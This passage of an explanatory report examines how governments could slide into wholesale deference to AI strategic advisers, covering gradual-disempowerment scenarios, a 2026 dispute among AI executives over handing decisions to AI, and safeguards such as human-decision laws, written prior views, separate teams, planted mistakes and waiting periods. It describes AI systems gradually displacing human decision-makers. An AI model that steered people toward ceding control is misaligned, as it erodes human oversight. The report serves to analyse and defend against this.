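Governments could look healthy throughout. Politicians would formally make the decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, even a prime minister with excellent judgment could find the adviser hard to overrule, because the economy and the civil service would by then depend on AI too.

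Laws requiring human oversight will probably help only for a while. They limit some of AI's benefits, so people have a reason to evade them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind. Its strongest competitors might then be the countries whose citizens have lost the most power.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. If a society's institutions were failing its people, strikes, unrest or political changes might interrupt that progress.

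In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also doubt that competition always rewards carelessness, since companies that put unsafe self-driving cars on the road lost out to more careful ones. Governments, however, get this kind of feedback much more slowly.

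Others question whether society serves people well even now. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions generally serve people fairly well. If even that is too generous, there is less to lose, but AI could still make things worse.

Nobody has shown that the whole sequence will happen. The easiest part to believe is that politicians will come to rely on AI, because this requires only that ministers keep asking for advice that is usually good. The claim that they could never stop relying on it is much harder to support.

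### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 25 November and based on unnamed sources, described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The sources said some employees think people will hand over authority, and in many cases should, if it can be done safely.

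The report cited remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he had told The New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where people make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

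Rival executives had been criticising the idea of a handover to AI without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted "people to have the agency over the future". At a conference that month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

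Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often desirable to let AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times,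 2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

All these executives sell AI systems and compete with each other, so their statements are weak evidence of what their products will do to governments. None of the three chief figures publicly favours letting AI govern. But Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to a strategic adviser. An AI system can work out from start to finish how to respond to the seizure of a fishing boat, and such work is a large part of governing. A government could hand over one such task after another without deciding to let AI govern.

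Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry accept that AI will sideline humans, though they don't want it to. In a Harvard lecture in October, he called this a "silent consensus" that exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expects AI to rule but says "It's not my preferred outcome". If ministers also came to believe that AI rule was inevitable, they might see no point in maintaining their ability to overrule their adviser and stop doing so, which would help to make the belief true.

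### One month without the adviser

A government can find out whether it could still overrule its adviser by asking whether it could handle one major decision for a month without it, and who would do the work. The decision should matter, but a delay shouldn't be dangerous. The government in the fishing example might choose its position for next year's talks on fishing quotas:

| Work | Who might do it | Sign of trouble |
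|---|---|---|
| Estimate fish stocks and the value of the catch | Scientists and economists at the fisheries ministry | They can't run their own model |
| Judge what the rival will accept | The embassy and former negotiators | Only one person knows the rival's negotiators, and she retires in March |
| Write three options | Foreign ministry staff | Every draft starts from the adviser's paper of last year |
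| Argue against the preferred option | The finance ministry | Its officials have no figures of their own |
| Carry out the decision | The navy, coastguard and ports | Their schedules come from the adviser and nobody can change them by hand |

The staff would also have to give up other chatbots, or they would only be replacing one AI adviser with another. At the end of the month, ministers would compare their position with one the adviser had prepared separately. The government would fail if it had no workable position of its own, or if ministers couldn't explain why they chose it. The adviser's position might well be better, but that alone wouldn't count as failure.

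A failure would also show what needs fixing. If the staff write a good plan but the cabinet won't consider it without the adviser's approval, the staff have the skills they need, but the cabinet puts too much of the burden of proof on them. If the plan is good but takes until week six, the government could probably overrule its adviser on quotas, but not when a rival has just seized three boats. Even a government that passes would learn little about how it would handle a crisis that lasts only hours.

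Officials can do the first part in an afternoon by writing a name beside each piece of work. If they can't think of a name, the government depends on the adviser for that work.

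## Institutional safeguards against wholesale deference

A government may defer to its AI adviser because ministers are rushed, afraid of blame or complacent, or because officials have lost their skills or skilled officials have left. A safeguard is a rule or routine meant to stop deference from becoming wholesale, and it has to act on at least one of these causes. For example, an extra day to decide won't help a minister who already disagrees with the adviser but is afraid to say so.

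Suppose somebody cuts an undersea power cable, and the adviser recommends seizing a foreign tanker that crossed the cable that night. The adviser may be right, but if it has confused two ships with similar names, somebody needs to notice before the navy boards the wrong one.

### Laws that require a human decision

The simplest safeguard is a rule that a person must make the decision, and the United States and China have agreed on one for nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), also from the White House, Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made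 this statement before.

Congress put a similar principle into the defence authorisation act for 2025, the annual law that sets US military policy. Section 1638, which the online collection of AI laws AGORA reproduces as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The section states a policy but does not ban anything or set a penalty.

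Congress may adopt a stricter rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, although a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the act, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

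A president could comply with the Lima statement and Section 1638 and defer completely to an AI adviser. If the adviser recommended a launch and he gave the order after reading two lines, a human would have made the decision and other humans would have carried it out. The Senate's draft might forbid this, depending on whether asking for advice counts as using AI for the decision. These rules keep people like Stanislav Petrov in the chain, and they impose little burden as long as nobody wants to automate a launch. But they were written to prevent delegation to machines, and they don't give a president more time or better reason to disagree with an adviser.

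For other weapons, the Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The Senate's draft would add some detail by requiring that people be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to keep records of how the system selected targets and a register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If the cut leaves too few staff to do the checks, the requirements could easily become a formality.

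### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them "remain aware" of this tendency, understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop the systems. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. A cabinet could require the same two-person check when an AI adviser supplies a fact such as the name of a tanker.

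The EU has postponed Article 14, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the change is already in force.

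Even then, the article will probably not apply to most AI strategic advisers. According to the European Commission, the Act exempts systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An adviser that also works on pensions might not qualify for this exemption, and the legal blog Verfassungsblog notes that national security is hard to separate from public security. But the high-risk rules mainly cover listed uses such as hiring, policing and welfare benefits, and advising a cabinet is not on the list.

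Governments could still copy the article's wording, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can warn ministers about over-reliance, but it can't give them more than ten minutes to read each paper. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent automation bias, the warning alone will do little.

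### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition only if important decisions get "meaningful human review".

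Green concludes from the research that people can't reliably do what these policies require. The policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting an algorithm that it couldn't defend on its own merits by saying that a person will check it. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

A parliament might refuse to let software decide whether to seize tankers, but accept an AI adviser whose recommendations the prime minister has to sign. If her review would not stop a bad recommendation, the software still largely makes the decision. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) calls this kind of oversight "procedural theater".

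Green is mainly concerned with officials who decide many similar cases, such as judges and social workers. People's ability to catch errors also varies more than his conclusion suggests. The West Point cadets, for instance, resisted most of the wrong advice they received. Green would keep human review, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits a high-stakes decision, with evidence that the planned human checks work. The agency would then publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

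A government that wanted an AI strategic adviser might have to show that its ministers catch most of the mistakes that testers plant in recommendations about sanctions. This requirement would guard against complacency, because the government would have to find out whether its checks work before relying on them. A parliamentary committee with access to classified information could examine the military uses.

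But no government could produce such evidence for decisions about war, because nobody has tested ministers. A parliament that insisted on it would have to refuse the official AI adviser, and leaders might go on asking chatbots on their phones, which leaves even less of a record. Parliament might instead accept a consultant's assurance, but the review would then become another formality.

### Writing down a view before seeing the advice

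A cabinet can also require its members to form a view before they see the recommendation. After the cable is cut, the cabinet secretary would hold back everything the adviser has written, including its summary of the evidence. Each minister would read the navy's report and write down which option she prefers, how sure she is and what would change her mind. The secretary would then release the recommendation, and any minister who changed her view would note why. The routine mainly counters complacency. It also records each minister's first answer, which is needed to measure how far the advice changed her view.

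Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar methods, which they call cognitive forcing because they push people to think at the moment of decision. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. Some participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either chose first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

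These three methods significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the suggestion and explanation straight away, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. People who like mental effort benefited more than others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A prime minister may therefore dislike an effective routine and want to drop it.

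In a later experiment, in 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI system's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first may have made them more stubborn rather than better at spotting mistakes, which could hurt a cabinet with a very accurate adviser. But they took no longer to do the task, so the routine may take less time than ministers fear.

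Requiring ministers to record their own view becomes a formality if they write "no firm view" or have an aide ask a chatbot for one. A government could also change how the AI adviser presents its advice. Spatola found that people came to rely more on AI systems that gave direct answers than on those that helped them deliberate, and that this reliance later made them worse at noticing even obvious errors. The adviser could therefore start with the evidence for and against each ship's involvement, and give its recommendation only when ministers asked.

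### Separate teams and devil's advocates

Ministers who write down their own views may still have taken them from the same AI-assisted briefings. A separate team could work on the question without AI, starting from the raw reports, and deliver its paper at the same time as the AI adviser's. A minister with doubts could then cite the team's paper, making it less risky to disagree. The team would also keep some analysts employed and their skills in use.

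If the team had six people and spent two weeks on each question, it could answer about 25 questions a year, in an office that may handle 1,000 papers. The government would have to reserve the team for the most important papers, and perhaps add a few at random so that no ministry could predict which ones would get a second look. In a crisis, the team might have only a day to answer a question.

Nobody seems to have tested such a team against an AI adviser, and the human precedents are mixed. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, American officials asked a separate group of analysts to reassess the evidence that he was in the house. Some of them put the chance as low as 40%, well below the CIA team's estimate. President Barack Obama ordered the raid anyway, but he knew how uncertain the evidence was. But the choice of members can easily determine a separate team's conclusions.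 In 1976, George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let a panel of outside experts write a rival assessment of the Soviet Union. Most of them already thought the CIA was too relaxed about the Soviet threat, and several of their more alarming claims about Soviet weapons turned out to be wrong.

A cheaper option is a devil's advocate, a person whose job is to argue against the recommendation. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups of business students who used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that aimed for consensus, but were less satisfied with the process. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues later found that people thought better when someone really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. An official who argues against every recommendation soon becomes predictable, and ministers can easily ignore her.

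A devil's advocate, even one who is right, helps only if leaders are willing to listen. Israel's military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after the surprise attack of October 1973. Fifty years later Hamas surprised the country again, and Israeli media reported that the head of the unit had sent out warnings in the weeks before.

### Exercises without the adviser

Officials can keep their skills by regularly working without the AI adviser. A government can use larger exercises, such as the one-month test, to find out which skills it has already lost.

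An experienced official who writes four of her 40 papers a year without AI may get enough practice to keep up her skills. But if a beginner needs to write about 50 papers without AI to learn the job, she would need more than twelve years at that rate. Junior officials should therefore do much more of their work without AI than their bosses do, although offices under pressure tend to do the opposite.

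Airlines offer a precedent. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, after finding that manual flying errors had increased. The following year Stephen Casner and colleagues published a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills had mostly survived years of automation and little practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who said they let their minds wander while the automation flew did worse at some of these tasks. An exercise in which officials type their own papers but copy last year's AI-written analysis would therefore give them no practice in analysis, the skill most at risk.

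The US Navy provides another precedent. The Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it pointless. It brought the training back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. The skill had survived because the US Merchant Marine Academy kept teaching it. However, a diplomat can't check her reading of a rival the way a ship's officer can check a position taken from the stars against the satellite's.

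Exercises take up working time, and the papers officials write during them may be worse. The exercises become a formality when everyone knows the scenario in advance or when officials use another chatbot on their phones.

A government can also test its staff during normal work by planting mistakes in the adviser's papers. Spatola recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after using a system repeatedly. Airport security does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of bags, then telling the screener whether she spotted them. Telling officials whether they caught the planted mistakes would probably help too, since people in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment rejected more wrong advice when they got immediate feedback and money for correct answers.

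Planting mistakes to test whether staff catch them would give only rough results. If an office plants 20 mistakes in a year and staff catch 10, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. Somebody must also remove every planted mistake before the prime minister acts on it.

### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

If officials must give reasons only when they reject an AI's recommendation, investigators looking into a failure will find a signed explanation for every override and none for the decisions that followed the advice. A government can reduce this imbalance by requiring the same note in both cases. For example, a prime minister deciding whether to seize a tanker or wait would record the strongest evidence against her choice and who checked it, whichever option she chose.

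In the earlier model of blame, the note would raise the minister's penalty for following bad advice, because critics could see that she never asked anyone to check the ship's name. If that penalty rose from 2 units to 8, while the penalty for wrongly overriding the adviser stayed at 10, she would override it once she was more than 56% sure it was wrong, rather than 83%.

Some evidence suggests that making people answerable improves their checking. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, students using an automated aid in simulated flight tasks showed less automation bias when they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed a similar experiment on public decisions to test whether making people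 accountable before they decide reduces selective adherence. Neither experiment compares requiring reasons only for overrides with requiring them for every decision, so the effect on blame remains a reasonable guess.

Requirements of this kind tend to pile up. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes how American agencies have had to produce ever longer records and explanations for courts and the public. Recently, changing one number in an air quality standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble. A cabinet should therefore limit the rule to its biggest decisions and keep each note to a page.

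Even a short note can become a formality. Judges in Kentucky could meet the bail law's requirement to give a reason by saying "flight risk", and a busy official could ask the AI adviser to write the case for accepting its own recommendation. A colleague who questions the minister about her note for five minutes would find out whether she understands it.

Caputo also proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests and versions, and that some updates require a new process. This would be useful for an AI strategic adviser, whose supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year. Ministers who trust the adviser because of last year's record may be relying on a different model from the one that produced it.

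### Waiting periods and hotlines

Waiting periods help prevent hasty decisions. A cabinet could adopt a rule against using force on an AI adviser's recommendation until ministers have had the evidence for 24 hours, unless the prime minister states in writing what the country would lose by waiting. If the target is a tanker three days from port, the delay does almost no harm and gives the navy time to check the ship's name. The prime minister would have to use the exception if a rival's soldiers were going to land on an island at midnight.

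Exceptions to safeguards can become routine. The Pentagon can waive its usual review of an autonomous weapon for an "urgent military need", but Congress now requires it to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected length. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) suggests also requiring a report whenever a waiver lasts longer than expected. A cabinet could tell parliament how many exceptions it has made to its own safeguards, even if the details stayed secret.

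A rule that delays action may also prompt people to act before it takes effect. In January 2016 China began halting share trading automatically when prices fell sharply. Many investors appear to have rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the regulator suspended the rule within a week. Similarly, a general who expects the adviser's report to start a 24-hour wait might ask for an order before the report arrives.

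Hotlines can give both sides more time. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct link. They used it in the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, when President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft heading east were going to help a damaged American ship. Without that message, Soviet officers would have had to guess why the aircraft were coming. In the cable dispute, the prime minister could ask the other country's leader where the tanker had been and compare the reply with the adviser's evidence.

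A hotline costs very little, but it is useful only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. High-level contact between the two militaries later resumed, and Biden and Xi agreed in Lima to continue it. A leader can use a hotline to learn something the AI adviser doesn't know, but loses part of that benefit by letting the adviser interpret the replies.

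### A pause after a grave error

Software engineers sometimes work with an "error budget". When a service fails more often than they have agreed to accept, they stop releasing new versions until they have found and fixed the problem. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes a similar rule for AI used in targeting. Credible evidence of grave harm to civilians would lead to three things:

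1. The military suspends the system for comparable missions.
2. Independent reviewers examine the data and how people approved the strike.
3. The government publicly explains what part the system played.

Hudson was writing four months after the strike on the school in Minab. No American rule requires such a pause, although the Red Cross has recommended retesting or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its safety, reliability or legality. A House draft of the 2027 defence act would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence operational planning, but it contains no automatic pause. Operational planning is closer to strategic advice than targeting is.

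The rule counters complacency by making people examine a system they had stopped questioning. It would be harder to apply to a strategic adviser, because a bombed school is visible within hours, while the harm from bad advice on sanctions may take years to appear and have several causes. The rule would need a trigger that people can observe, such as the navy boarding the wrong ship. Officials who depend on the adviser would have a reason to blame such an event on human error. A rival could also fake an atrocity to get the system switched off. And if nobody can do the work without the system, the government will turn it back on as soon as it can, whatever the reviewers have found.

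### Would a government keep rules that slow it down?

Such rules are hardest to keep when a government fears falling behind. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo in which Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told the department that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The Senate committee whose draft emphasises human judgment also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

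A government might gain by openly giving up human control. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. When an automated system would carry out the threat, MPs were 9 percentage points more likely to support backing down, and the public was 13 points more likely to believe the threat. MPs did not find the automated threat more believable on average, so the advantage is uncertain. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding treaty against automated launch but accept that verifying compliance might be impossible.

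A government that deferred to an adviser in private would gain no bargaining power from it, because its rivals could not see that it was deferring. Rivals also could not see whether a cabinet was keeping a waiting period, so governments can't easily agree to slow down together.

After the First World War, members of the League of Nations promised to submit serious disputes to arbitration or inquiry, and not to go to war until three months after the result. Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 anyway. The League's Council found that Italy had broken the promise, but the sanctions that followed were too weak to stop the war.

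Some rules that slow action have survived intense competition. By the early 1960s the United States had begun to require at least two people to act together to handle a nuclear weapon or launch a nuclear missile. It kept this rule for the rest of the Cold War, although one person could have acted faster. The rule was worth keeping whatever the Soviet Union did, because it protected the United States from a disastrous mistake of its own. It has never applied to the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

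A day's delay before a government's own first move, such as seizing a tanker, rarely helps a rival much, so a government is most likely to keep a waiting period that covers only such moves. It would probably abandon one that made its forces wait while under attack.

### Which safeguards act on which causes

In the table, "tested" means an experiment found that the safeguard had this effect on people using automated advice, though the experiment did not involve a cabinet. "Plausible" means a good argument or a precedent from elsewhere supports the safeguard, and "doubtful" means the evidence or the argument is weak. A dash means the safeguard does not address the cause. Only two of the safeguards address lost staff, and both require a government to pay people for work that the adviser could do more cheaply.

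| Safeguard | Haste | Blame | Complacency | Skill loss | Lost staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law requiring a human decision | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | – | – |
| Evidence that checks work, before adoption | – | – | Plausible | – | – |
| Writing down a view first | – | – | Tested | Plausible | – |
| Separate team without AI | Doubtful | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Devil's advocate | – | Doubtful | Plausible | – | – |
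| Exercises without AI | Plausible | – | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Planted mistakes | – | – | Plausible | Plausible | – |
| Reasons for accepting and rejecting | – | Plausible | Plausible | – | – |
| Waiting period | Plausible | – | Doubtful | – | – |
| Hotline between leaders | Plausible | – | – | – | – |
| Pause after a grave error | – | – | Plausible | Doubtful | – |
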